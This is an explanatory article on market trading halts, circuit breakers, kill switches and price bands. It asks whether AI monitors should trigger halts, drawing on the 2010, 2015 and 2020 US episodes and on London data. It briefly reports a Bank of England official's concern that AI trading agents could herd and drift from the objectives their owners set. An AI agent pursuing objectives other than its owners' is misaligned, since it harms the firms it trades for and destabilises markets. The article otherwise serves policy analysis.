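# Trading halts triggered by AI monitors: design, failure modes and audit

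## What a trading halt is, and why AI monitors are proposed

A trading halt is a temporary stop to buying and selling, either in one security or across a whole market. Many exchanges halt trading automatically. When a price moves past a published limit, trading stops for a set time, and no official has to decide anything. Traders call such a mechanism a circuit breaker, and the condition that starts the halt is its trigger. (In AI research "circuit breaker" is also the name of an unrelated technique that interrupts harmful processing inside a language model.)

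Regulators now ask whether these mechanisms will still work once AI systems do much of the trading. One possible response is to use an AI monitor, a system that reads market data and raises an alarm that may lead to a halt. As of autumn 2026, halts are triggered by fixed rules or called by exchange staff at their discretion, and no exchange is publicly known to stop its whole market on the output of a trained model.

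### How selling outruns buying

A modern stock exchange is mostly a system for matching the orders that traders send it. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, while a market order trades at whatever price is available. Unmatched limit orders wait in the order book. The highest price among the waiting buy orders is the bid, and the lowest among the waiting sell orders is the offer. A trade happens when a new order matches a waiting one.

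Liquidity is how easily someone can trade a large amount without moving the price much. In an order book, it depends on how many shares the waiting orders cover and how close those orders are to the current price. Suppose buyers have placed orders for 500 shares of a stock at $25.00, 300 at $24.90, 200 at $24.50 and 400 at $23.50. A market order to sell 1,200 shares uses up the first 1,000 and sells the last 200 at $23.50, so a single order has lowered the price by 6% without any news.

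Many of the orders in the book come from market makers, firms that post buy and sell orders together and earn the difference. Their algorithms can withdraw those orders in a fraction of a second, and are often programmed to do so. The October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) describes how firms program trading algorithms to cut risk or shut down when volatility is high, especially when prices move in ways that are new to the algorithm. Each of these safeguards protects one firm, but many can trigger at once, even when every firm's software is working correctly. Buyers then leave the book while sellers keep coming, so the next sale moves the price further and triggers more safeguards.

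The IMF's evidence that liquidity vanishes this way is indirect. High-frequency traders cancel many orders, and in US data the cancellation rate falls as implied volatility (the size of swing that option prices imply) rises. The share of hidden orders, which large investors use when liquidity is thin, rises at the same time. Both patterns fit a retreat by fast traders, though neither shows which traders left. However, the same chapter shows that sudden jumps in US stock prices have become rarer over about two decades, and algorithmic trading may have helped, so the case for halts rests on a small number of very bad days.

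### Stopping the whole market

The bluntest kind of trading halt is the market-wide circuit breaker. In the United States, it depends only on how far the S&P 500 index has fallen from the previous day's close, so a rise never triggers it. *Stock market circuit breakers*, an official US page for investors, lists three thresholds. A fall of 7% (Level 1) or 13% (Level 2) before 3:25 p.m. Eastern Time stops trading for 15 minutes; after that time, neither has any effect. A fall of 20% (Level 3) at any time ends trading for the day. The markets convert these percentages into index points every day, so the exact triggers are known before trading opens.

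According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each happen only once a day. If the index falls 7% and keeps falling after trading resumes, the next halt comes at 13%. These halts last at least fifteen minutes, but can last longer because stocks reopen through auctions, some of which need a person to run them. Traders can still ask to cancel waiting orders during a halt. NYSE's options markets also stop, and the exchange voids any options trade executed after the trigger.

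The mechanism halted trading on four days in March 2020, which the broker TD Ameritrade lists as the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. On the 9th, the S&P 500 was down 7% within five minutes of the start of trading (Morris, 2020, *Wall Street circuit breakers*).

### Price bands and pauses in a single stock

A single stock can collapse while the index barely moves, so US stocks also have price bands, which are ranges around a recent reference price outside which no trade may take place. The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) plan sets the rules for these bands. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, approved the plan as a pilot in 2012, after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices fell steeply and largely recovered within minutes. The SEC made the plan permanent in 2019.

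On the LULD Plan's own account, the reference price is the arithmetic mean of eligible trades over the previous five minutes, and the band follows from a single formula:

price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The percentage depends on the stock's tier and its previous closing price. Tier 1 includes stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000 (an index of large companies), along with some exchange-traded products. Nearly everything else is in Tier 2.

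| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the bands double in width for all Tier 1 stocks and for low-priced Tier 2 stocks. The reference price changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%, which prevents frequent small shifts in the bands.

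If the stock in the earlier example belongs to Tier 1 and has a reference price of $25, its band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. The last 200 shares can no longer sell at $23.50, because that bid is below the band. If the seller offers them at $23.75 instead, the best offer equals the band's lower limit and the stock enters a Limit State. Unless buyers take the shares or the seller withdraws them within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, which it may extend by another five minutes.

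When the best bid has dropped below the band but no Limit State has begun, the formula does not require a pause, but the listing exchange may declare one if it judges that trading in the stock has departed from its normal character.

Human judgment will play a larger role in overnight trading. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca plan to trade from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., starting on 6 December 2026 according to the National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved the exchanges' proposal for a much simpler price band during those hours. The band generally runs from 20% below the lower to 20% above the higher of two prices, the official close and the last ordinary-sized sale as of 7:45 p.m. The exchanges calculate it once, before the session opens. Hitting the band does not trigger an automatic pause,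 but the listing exchange may halt the stock at its discretion, for instance when orders keep arriving outside the band. A stock that it halts stays halted for the rest of the night. The SEC describes these hours as having lower liquidity and wider spreads, so some of the most fragile trading in the US will rely on a fixed band and a human decision. The exchanges call this a first phase and intend to revise it using the evidence they gather.

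### Kill switches

A kill switch cancels the orders of one firm, algorithm or agent and stops it from sending more, while everyone else keeps trading. European law sets out the requirements for cancellation. Article 12 of the UK version, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires an investment firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue it is connected to, and to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, reads the EU rule the same way in *Kill functionality* (2017) and considers an effective switch essential to the orderly functioning of the market.

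Trading venues also have a switch, for narrower purposes. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, as published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, has venues cancel a member's orders when the member asks because it cannot delete them itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or when the market operator or the regulator has ordered a suspension.

The United States focused on filtering orders before they reach an exchange, an earlier step than a kill switch, which removes orders already in the book. The SEC's *Rule 15c3-5*, which dates from November 2010, ended the practice of giving customers unfiltered access to an exchange. Brokers must now block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds or that look erroneous. With limited exceptions, they must also keep direct and exclusive control of these checks.

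All of these controls work best when somebody can identify the participant at fault. That is not possible with herding in the loose sense, which means traders acting alike. (Economists often reserve the word for traders who follow others against their own information.) If a thousand agents sell for the same reason, each inside its own limits, no single one is at fault and it is not obvious whose trading to shut off. The remaining option is to halt trading in the stock or the whole market, which requires deciding what should trigger the halt.

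### The parts of an AI-triggered halt

Any automatic halt can be divided into data, a monitor, a decision rule, an action and a restart. Limit Up-Limit Down already has all five. An AI version would change some of them and could leave others unchanged.

| Part | Limit Up-Limit Down today | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Trades of the last five minutes and current best quotes | Also the depth of the order book, cancellations, related markets |
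| Monitor | An average and a percentage | A trained model that scores how disorderly trading is, or soon will be |
| Decision rule | A Limit State that lasts 15 seconds | A score above a chosen threshold, with or without a person's consent |
| Action | A five-minute pause in one stock | The same pause, a narrower band, or a kill switch for some agents |
| Restart | The listing exchange reopens the stock | The same, or a delay until the score falls |

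The important difference is the trigger. A fixed trigger is a published rule, so anyone with the trade data can work out the band on a $25 stock and know at what price trading will stop. A learned trigger is the output of a trained model, and an outsider cannot calculate it in advance from the rulebook. But it can respond to things a price rule ignores, such as buyers withdrawing from the order book before the price has moved.

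How much authority to give the model is a separate choice. With the least authority, it only raises an alarm, and an official decides whether to halt trading. This would need little new law in the US, since listing exchanges already have discretion to halt a stock in some conditions, and the model would only change what their staff look at. The weakness of this approach is that an official may have time to act on an alert during a ten-minute decline but has none during a ten-second one.

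A model could also tune a fixed rule. It might set the next day's percentage for each stock, or widen the bands on a day when news justifies large moves. The exchange would publish the result before it applied, so traders would still know the percentage in advance. The process for setting it would change considerably, though, because amendments to the US plan currently need SEC approval, and a model that reset the bands every morning could not wait for that.

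The last possibility is a model that halts trading without a person reviewing its score first. This is the version people would picture from headlines, and mistakes do the most harm here. A false halt, meaning a halt in a market that would have stayed orderly without it, stops people from trading when they need to, and no official has had the chance to catch the error.

### Where the idea comes from

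This debate draws mainly on two official texts, neither of which proposes that a model should halt a market. The earlier one, the IMF's chapter of October 2024, recommends that authorities and trading venues determine whether they need new volatility response mechanisms, or changes to existing ones, for crashes that might start in AI-driven trading. It adds that existing circuit breakers "may need to be re-parameterized in light of changing market structures", which means choosing new numbers for them, such as a different percentage, a different time window or a longer pause. The recommendation doesn't specify who would choose these numbers. The chapter also warns that poorly designed breakers can worsen volatility and interfere with price discovery, the process by which trading establishes what an asset is worth.

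The IMF had little direct evidence of AI-driven crashes, so it looked at exchange-traded funds (ETFs) in which AI picks the holdings. *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (Abbas, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the IMF's chapter by some of the staff who worked on it, reports that these funds turn over their holdings about once a month, while a typical actively managed equity fund takes much more than a year. Three of the AI funds traded more heavily in the turmoil of March 2020. But this is weak evidence of how a market full of AI traders would behave, because the three funds were small and AI-driven ETFs together held less than $1 billion. The IMF called AI's overall effect on stability highly uncertain. It also set out a favourable case, in which AI-driven algorithms cope with a wider range of conditions than older ones and withdraw less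 under stress.

The LULD Plan runs the US price bands, and its *LULD 2025 Annual Report* concludes that the year's evidence gave no reason to recalibrate them. This conclusion is reasonable for the market of 2025, but it doesn't establish how the bands would perform in a kind of crash that the market has not yet had.

The other text is *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech that Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June 2026. She warned that AI agents which respond alike to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress, especially if their objectives drift from the ones their owners gave them. She then described simulations that the Bank is running with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a body that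 serves central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design produce herding. She said this work "can also explore" several ways to reduce the risk: whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough, whether an agent's objective could include public policy goals, and "whether guardrails are needed, analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

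Breeden identified a question for research. She presented AI models as the possible cause of the trouble and did not say what would detect it or who would stop the trading. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* went further and made one item on a research list its main news, although the body of the article reports that the Bank is considering whether kill switches are needed.

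The idea of an AI-triggered halt combines that question with two other passages in the same speech, though Breeden did not propose such a halt herself. She said that relying on a human in the loop for every action of an agent is unlikely to be realistic. She also said that AI should transform how central banks monitor the system, perhaps with a "digital twin" in which they could simulate how participants interact. The argument is that software should trigger the halt because people are too slow to supervise the agents and software is good at watching markets. That conclusion does not follow from her remarks, since a fixed price rule also acts without a human in the loop, and does so today.

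### How much AI trades and watches today

The IMF dates the active use of machine learning in finance to about twenty years ago, but Breeden is worried about agents, systems that decide and act without a person approving each step. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading systems built on large language models, describes four components. Perception takes in prices, text and charts, and memory stores past experience. Reasoning uses both to reach a decision, which an execution module converts into orders.

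Researchers have built many trading agents. The survey covers 185 studies up to the end of September 2026, and 80 of them describe systems that issue trading actions and report how those systems did in a backtest (a replay of past prices), a simulation or a live market. Only 47 of the 80 report explicit transaction costs, and 50 report splitting their data in time order. Without such a split, a system can profit from information it could not have had at the time. Many of the published results are therefore a poor guide to how such agents would trade with real money, and an even poorer guide to how thousands of them trading at once would affect prices.

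Deployment is well behind the research. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, citing a practitioners' review from the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body. The law firm HSF Kramer's *Fintech roundup* (2026) summarises a finding that fully autonomous trading systems are not yet present in financial markets, but this probably comes from the same review, so the two statements may be one piece of evidence. *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee also judged, on 1 April 2026, that firms had yet to deploy agentic tools in ways that pose systemic risk, but warned that the risk could rise rapidly. Breeden likewise expects that firms' use of agents could change quickly, noting that the length of software task AI models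 can complete had been doubling about every four months on a 2024 measure.

The IMF describes financial authorities using AI to detect anomalies in prices, volumes and volatility, and lists real-time transaction monitoring as a possible further use. According to its figures, which cover supervisors but not exchanges, 79% of advanced economies and 54% of emerging and developing ones had some form of "SupTech" (new technology for supervision) in 2023, up from 50% and 31% a year earlier. SupTech includes tools that check whether a bank's report is complete as well as tools that follow trades. Halting trading is also harder than surveillance. An investigator can discard a surveillance model's false alert the next morning, but a model that halts trading has to be right within seconds, on the kind of day that appears least often in its training data.

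## Deciding whether a fixed price rule is enough

Anyone designing a halt must first decide whether to add a learned trigger to a published price rule. Adding one is worthwhile only if price rules have failed in ways that better detection would have prevented. Exchanges have used price rules for decades, but most of the useful evidence comes from a few very bad days.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

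The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator. The Can Turtles Fly blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the executive summary.

Prices fell early in the day on news of the European debt crisis. Investors can trade the whole S&P 500 through the E-Mini, a futures contract on the index listed at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). By 2:30 p.m. the waiting buy orders for this contract had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

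At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its algorithm targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and completed the sale in 20 minutes. The company had once needed more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts using manual orders and algorithms that did account for price and time.

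High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand, and they began selling too after building up about 3,300. They also traded heavily with one another, which raised the volume, and the fund's algorithm sold faster as volume rose. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to stocks.

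Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. Waiting buy orders were down to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell 1.7% in those 15 seconds. Much of that drop happened in half a second. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME, said sales of 1,100 contracts lowered the price by 12.75 points in that time.

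CME's Stop Logic, a fixed trigger, pauses trading in a contract when stop orders, which turn into sales once the price falls to a chosen level, threaten to set one another off. At 2:45:28 it paused the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price soon began to rise, even though the fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

Individual stocks had no comparable protection across all exchanges, and many had their worst minutes after the futures pause. Many market makers' automated systems had shut down when prices moved past pre-set limits, and staff had to work out whether the prices were real before restarting the systems. Some firms left the market completely. Orders to sell at any price were then filled against stub quotes, placeholder bids as low as a penny that market makers posted to satisfy a duty to quote. In the 20 minutes from 2:40 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in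 over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from earlier prices. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the close.

The market-wide circuit breaker never fired, because its first threshold was then a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average and the Dow's loss of nearly 1,000 points was roughly 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading after 2:30 p.m., according to *Harmonized circuit breakers*, a paper published by the UK government. The rule for futures fired in time to end the fall in futures, but the market-wide rule was too loose to help.

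A monitor that tracked the order book could have raised an alarm before the large sale began, because more than half of the waiting buy orders for E-Mini futures had already gone. But buy orders for SPY, a heavily traded fund that tracks the same index, had shrunk by only 20%, so the warning was less clear than it looks from the futures data alone. Trading volume would have been a misleading signal because it rose as liquidity vanished. The seller's algorithm sold more as volume rose, which made the crash worse.

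### From single-stock breakers to price bands

Five weeks later, on 10 June 2010, the SEC (2010) approved the first repair, a five-minute pause for any stock in a pilot programme whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes. The pilot covered the S&P 500, and in September the SEC extended it to the Russell 1000 and some exchange-traded funds. The breakers worked only from 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m., which excluded the often volatile final minutes (Washington Examiner, *SEC puts in new ‘circuit breaker’ rules*).

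The trigger had a more basic flaw because it responded to trades that had already happened. A single trade at a mistyped price 10% away from the market would halt a stock that was otherwise trading normally. Within days of the launch, mistaken trades at about twice the market price halted shares of the Washington Post Company. The September package included clearer rules for cancelling erroneous trades, but cancelling a trade does not undo the halt it caused.

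Limit Up-Limit Down, which replaced the single-stock breakers, deals with this by blocking trades outside the band. A mistaken order can still reach the edge of the band, but other traders then have 15 seconds to trade against it before a pause begins.

Suppose a Tier 1 stock has a reference price of $40, so its band runs from $38 to $42. If one large sale pushes the best offer down 5% to $38 and the offer stays there for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

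Now suppose the same stock falls by 40 cents a minute instead. If trades are evenly spread, the average price over the last five minutes equals the price two and a half minutes ago, which is $1 above the current price. The reference price can lag by up to another 1%, or about 40 cents, because smaller changes do not move it. The stock therefore trades at most about $1.40 below its reference price, while the lower limit starts out $2 below it. After 20 minutes the stock has fallen 20%, to $32, without touching the band, because the band has moved down with it.

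In any steady fall of *r* percent a minute, the price is about 2.5*r* percent below its five-minute average, plus up to 1% for the lag. A 5% band therefore cannot stop a steady fall slower than about 1.6% a minute, however long it lasts.

In the 2010 crash, the index fund SPY came close to this limit. It lost about 3% in four minutes and about another 3% in the next half-minute. If it fell steadily within each period, its lowest price was about 4.5% below its five-minute average. Today's bands would have prevented the one-penny trades in individual stocks, but they might not have paused SPY.

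The exchanges also lowered the thresholds of the market-wide circuit breaker and replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500 as its benchmark, following what IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) describes as a consensus that the breaker should have triggered.

### August 2015

The price bands had their first severe test on the morning of 24 August 2015, when US stocks opened sharply lower after falls abroad. SEC staff found that, in the first 15 minutes, over a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 and over two-fifths of those in the Nasdaq-100 hit daily lows at least 10% below the previous close.

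InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts that day. Many securities halted more than once, so accounts that refer to 1,278 halted securities overstate the number affected. Exchange-traded products accounted for 1,058 of the halts, spread across 327 products, an average of more than three each. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

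The price of an exchange-traded fund normally stays close to the value of the shares it owns, because traders buy one and sell the other whenever a gap opens. That morning, nearly half of the securities held by the funds did not start trading on time on the New York Stock Exchange, so traders could not be sure what the funds were worth. In Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*, Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, says that some products appeared to trade at sharp discounts to the value of their assets. Late openings cannot be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 also swung violently even though all the Nasdaq-listed stocks had opened on schedule.

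The rule fired in time, but the pauses often failed to restore order. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes one critic who thought five minutes was too short for the underlying markets to stabilise, so thinly traded stocks and funds soon halted again. *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, a summary by the securities industry's trade body, SIFMA, reports a different complaint from Eric Noll, who ran the broker Convergex. He said that market makers often stayed out of the auctions that reopened the stocks, which prolonged the cycle. Both complaints concern what happened after the rule fired, so a more sophisticated trigger would have stopped the same funds without making them easier to reopen.

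### March 2020

Before 2020, the US market-wide circuit breaker had fired only once, in 1997, according to Sidley's *2020 Hindsight*. In 2020 it fired four times in eight trading days, each time at the 7% threshold. The fullest record of the 2020 halts is the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by a committee of exchanges and their industry advisers.

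| Date | Halt began (Eastern Time) | S&P 500 at the close, against the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The committee concluded that the mechanism worked as intended and appeared to calm the market without causing harm. Quoted prices became less volatile soon after each reopening, and every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the exchanges' trade body, the World Federation of Exchanges, also reports a favourable result. Both groups have an interest in whether halts work, and neither could observe the same mornings without a halt to see whether volatility would have subsided anyway.

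Judged by its own threshold, the breaker fired in time on all four days, but it is harder to say whether the halts were necessary. On three of the days, prices were adjusting to a worse economic outlook and the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt, so these were not flash crashes that a pause could reverse. A halt can still be useful in those conditions, but its purpose is then to give people time to read the news and find cash.

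The halt on 16 March is the most doubtful of the four. It came one second after the opening, before most stocks in the index had completed an opening auction. After the reopening, the listing exchanges paused more individual stocks than on any of the other three days, more often because prices were rising too fast than because they were falling. The committee considered preventing halts so soon after the opening and decided against it.

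The futures halt at CME was the only part of the system that was clearly late. CME did not receive the stock exchanges' halt messages automatically, so its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped the futures by hand about a minute later, by which time about 4,400 contracts had traded. An automatic data connection would fix this without a model.

Thinning liquidity gave little warning of the halt on 18 March. Between 12:50 and 12:55 p.m., a minute before the price crossed the threshold, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was close to its calm January level in most groups of stocks, so a monitor that tracked only those quotes would have detected little wrong. Perhaps little was wrong apart from the price, in which case a good learned trigger would have let trading continue while the fixed rule stopped it.

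### London and Stockholm

During the period examined in the FCA's *Catching a falling knife* (2017), the London Stock Exchange stopped trading in its largest stocks for a five-minute auction if the next trade would be more than 3% away from the last one, or more than 8% away from the price set in the last auction. Unlike the US limits, the second threshold does not follow the price down, so it can stop a slow fall. If the last auction for the $40 stock that loses 40 cents a minute had set its price at $40, London's rule would stop trading just below $36.80, after eight minutes.

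London's circuit breakers halted trading 20,349 times between January 2014 and June 2015, but only 397 of these halts involved the FTSE 350, the index of larger companies. The FCA excluded halts near the opening and closing auctions, those linked to news and those caused by rising prices, which left 51 sudden falls. A few were over in seconds, but most lasted several minutes or longer.

In these 51 cases the rule generally triggered in time. Trading costs rose shortly before the halt and again just after it, then quickly returned to normal. Trading did not move to rival venues during the auction, although European law allowed it to. High-frequency traders were net buyers during the falls, while large investment banks sold heavily. The FCA judged that the breakers were broadly working as intended. But the study did not compare these falls with similar ones that had no halt, so it does not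 show that the halts restored order. For the same reason, a project at Cambridge's Keynes Fund could not isolate the effect on the halted stock, though it found signs that London's halts keep trouble from spreading to other stocks.

Some of the excluded halts were probably needless. An FCA official, Schooling-Latter, told Markets Media that careless or incorrect orders had caused some of the roughly 9,700 halts in 2014. About three-quarters of that year's halts were in illiquid securities, where one badly priced order can move the price a long way.

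The fixed rule also missed events. Aquilina, Ysusi and colleagues, also at the FCA, studied sharp price swings that did not trigger London's breakers. During these swings, traders (mostly high-frequency firms) moved their waiting orders to worse prices, which amplified the move. The order book had thinned considerably by the time the price turned. A learned trigger could pick up this sort of pattern. But the prices turned without a halt, so a monitor that stopped trading each time it saw the pattern might mostly have produced false halts.

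The Nordic flash crash of 2 May 2022 started when a Citigroup trader in London, meaning to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, mistakenly created one worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but $1.4 billion of shares reached European exchanges before the trader cancelled the rest. Stockholm's main index briefly fell by about 8%, so any halts in single stocks came too late to contain the damage. The order was best stopped inside the bank, where a firm limit on order size would have blocked it before it reached an exchange's monitor.

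### What a learned trigger could add

The strongest argument for a learned trigger is that price is often the last thing to change. In 2010, buyers had been leaving the E-Mini for hours before its price collapsed. A fixed rule could also watch the order book, but its threshold would be hard to set. The normal quantity of waiting orders varies by stock and time of day, and it drops every morning that traders are nervous. A threshold strict enough to catch the 2010 crash early might also halt trading on dozens of days when no crash followed. A trained model can compare the order book with what is normal under similar conditions, and also consider cancellations and the direction of trading.

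A model can also combine data from several markets. In 2010, selling spread from futures to funds and stocks, and in 2015, fund prices diverged from the prices of their holdings. The US price bands are calculated separately for each security and don't account for either link. However, some links are simple enough for a published rule. For example, an exchange could extend the pause in a fund for as long as a stated share of its holdings is not trading.

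Slow falls are the weakest of the usual arguments for using a trained model instead of a fixed price rule. The US price bands miss slow falls and some simulated crashes, but London's second threshold shows that a fixed number can solve much of the problem. Anyone who compares a trained model with the US bands alone will credit the model with improvements that a better fixed rule could deliver more cheaply.

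### What the fixed rule does well

A fixed price rule is public, so all traders can plan for a halt with the same information. With a learned trigger, firms that can afford to study its past alarms would predict the next one better than everyone else. However, traders who expect a halt under a public rule may rush to sell before it happens (the magnet effect).

Exchanges can also rehearse a fixed rule from start to finish. The US market data processors test the market-wide breaker four times a year, and every exchange must join at least two of the tests. Staff know the right outcome beforehand because a 7% fall must produce a halt. They could rehearse the messages that follow a learned trigger in the same way, but they would have no rule for judging whether the model should have fired.

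Speed is not a reason to prefer the model either. During the March 2020 halts, the data processor compared the S&P 500 with its thresholds once a second, and the breach messages halted trading in more than 9,000 securities. The price bands act even faster, because they block a bad trade before it happens. A learned trigger can be faster only by firing before the price has moved far, when the evidence of trouble is weakest.

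Fixed rules are also easier to repair. The 2010 crash showed a clear flaw in the market's circuit breaker, which had no 10% halt after 2:30 p.m. and so was useless against a crash at 2:45. In 2020 a task force of exchanges, regulators and trading firms recommended that CME change its overnight limit on futures from a 5% fall to 7%, to match the stock market's, and CME did so that October. Engineers can retrain a model after a mistake, but they cannot point to the line that was wrong as they can with a fixed rule.

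### A test for adding a learned trigger

A designer can mostly determine whether a fixed price rule is enough before building anything, by replaying past and simulated crashes against the current rule. A learned trigger can improve on that rule if four conditions hold.

1. The current rule missed some harmful falls or caught them too late. A price that recovers within seconds, before many people have traded on it, does not count.
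2. No simple published rule catches the same falls with as few false halts. The candidates should include a second threshold like London's and explicit links between markets.
3. The model's alarm comes early enough for a halt to change the outcome, and the model raises few alarms on turbulent days that stayed orderly. The days without a market-wide halt between late February and the start of May 2020 would make a demanding sample.
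4. Stopping trading is the right remedy. In August 2015 the difficulty was reopening, and in Stockholm it was an order that should never have left the bank.

Of the episodes above, only the 2010 crash comes close to meeting all four conditions. Even in that case, the argument for using a model depends on whether its designers can tell a dangerous loss of buyers from the caution buyers normally show on a bad day.

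## Choosing the signals and building the monitor

A fixed price rule needs only recent trades, but a monitor that has to raise an alarm before the price collapses needs signals that change earlier. These signals differ in how much warning they give and in who else can read them. Access matters because traders with the same data can act on a warning before the halt.

### What a monitor can read

| Signal | How early it moves | Who else sees it |
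|---|---|---|
| Prices | With the fall itself | Everyone |
| Order-book depth | Hours ahead in 2010, barely at all on 18 March 2020 | Anyone who buys the exchange's order data, except for hidden orders |
| Order imbalance (buying against selling) | Minutes to hours, on disputed evidence | Anyone with trade data, after estimating which trades were buys |
| Cancelled and changed orders | Seconds to minutes | Buyers of the full order feed, usually without names |
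| Links between markets | A fraction of a second to a few minutes | Fast traders who buy data from both markets |
| News | Before the fall if the news causes it, otherwise never | Everyone, but fast readers first |
| Positions and identities | Possibly before the first order | Each firm for its own trades, exchanges for their members, regulators often only later |

Prices are the simplest signal, but they can reach a monitor late. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) examined the time stamps on trades in the index fund SPY during the crash of 6 May 2010. At about the time the crash started, reports of some trades began reaching the public feed late, and the delay grew. When it reached 90 seconds, the late trades began to be labelled as delayed, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. It is unclear whether the stale data drove traders away or the rush of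 trading slowed the reports. Either way, a monitor using this feed would have worked from old prices in the worst minutes of the crash. A monitor therefore needs data directly from each exchange and a check on the time stamps.

Depth was a warning sign hours before the 2010 crash, but orders far from the current price are a poor guide. In the hour before the crash, sell orders for E-Mini futures increasingly outweighed buy orders, but only at prices far from the current one. These distant orders fit the later allegation by US authorities, who charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with spoofing (placing orders with no intention of trading). Aldrich and colleagues found little or no relationship between distant imbalances and later prices on the days they tested. A monitor should therefore give most weight to orders near the current price, which are also riskier to fake because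 someone may trade against them.

Evidence is mixed on whether cancellations signal that market makers are leaving. In *Beyond Circuit Breakers*, Kemler, Nasrallah and Veryzhenko studied 125 automatic halts in French shares on Euronext Paris in 2016. In the ten minutes before a halt, specialist high-frequency traders changed an average of 5,884 orders, against 3,309 in the same ten minutes of a normal day, but they cancelled a smaller share of their orders than usual (59% against 67%). This drop is only weakly significant, but a designer who assumed that cancellations always rise before a halt would have been wrong here.

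Futures prices in Chicago generally move shortly before share prices, and fast traders already exploit this lead. In 2010 the lead stretched to minutes, since many shares traded at their worst prices after futures trading had paused. A monitor for shares should therefore also read futures data, mainly to detect that a fall is spreading.

Data on traders' positions and identities could give the earliest warning. The fund company that sold 75,000 E-Mini contracts in 2010 knew its plan before anyone else could see an order. But Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, point out that most such data stay inside the firm, and that legal and organisational barriers often keep authorities from sharing what they do collect. In 2008 nobody had an overall view of the market for structured credit, the repackaged loans at the centre of the financial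 crisis. Mandatory trade reporting has since helped, but the legal and organisational barriers remain.

Knowing traders' identities also helps less when everyone is selling. In the Paris data, the French markets regulator sorts traders into specialist high-frequency firms, investment banks that also trade at high frequency, and all other, slower traders. In the five minutes before the halts on falling prices, all three groups were net sellers on average. The banks had the largest average net sales, about €474,000, while the slower traders had the largest median. Kemler and colleagues mostly blame the slower traders, but someone looking only at the averages would blame the banks.

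### How VPIN works

The best-documented attempt at an early-warning trigger is VPIN, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading. VPIN is a formula rather than a trained model, but its designers faced the same choices as anyone who builds a learned monitor, and other researchers have tested it publicly. *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara, 2012) sets out the version that most later tests use.

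Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do. Easley and colleagues call orders "toxic" when market makers lose to them in this way, perhaps without noticing. Once market makers notice, they withdraw and liquidity disappears.

An older model expresses this risk as a probability. Suppose that news arrives in a trading period with probability α. If it does, informed traders send orders at rate μ, all on the same side of the market. Uninformed buyers and uninformed sellers each send orders at rate ε, whether there is news or not. The share of orders that come from informed traders is then

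PIN = αμ / (αμ + 2ε)

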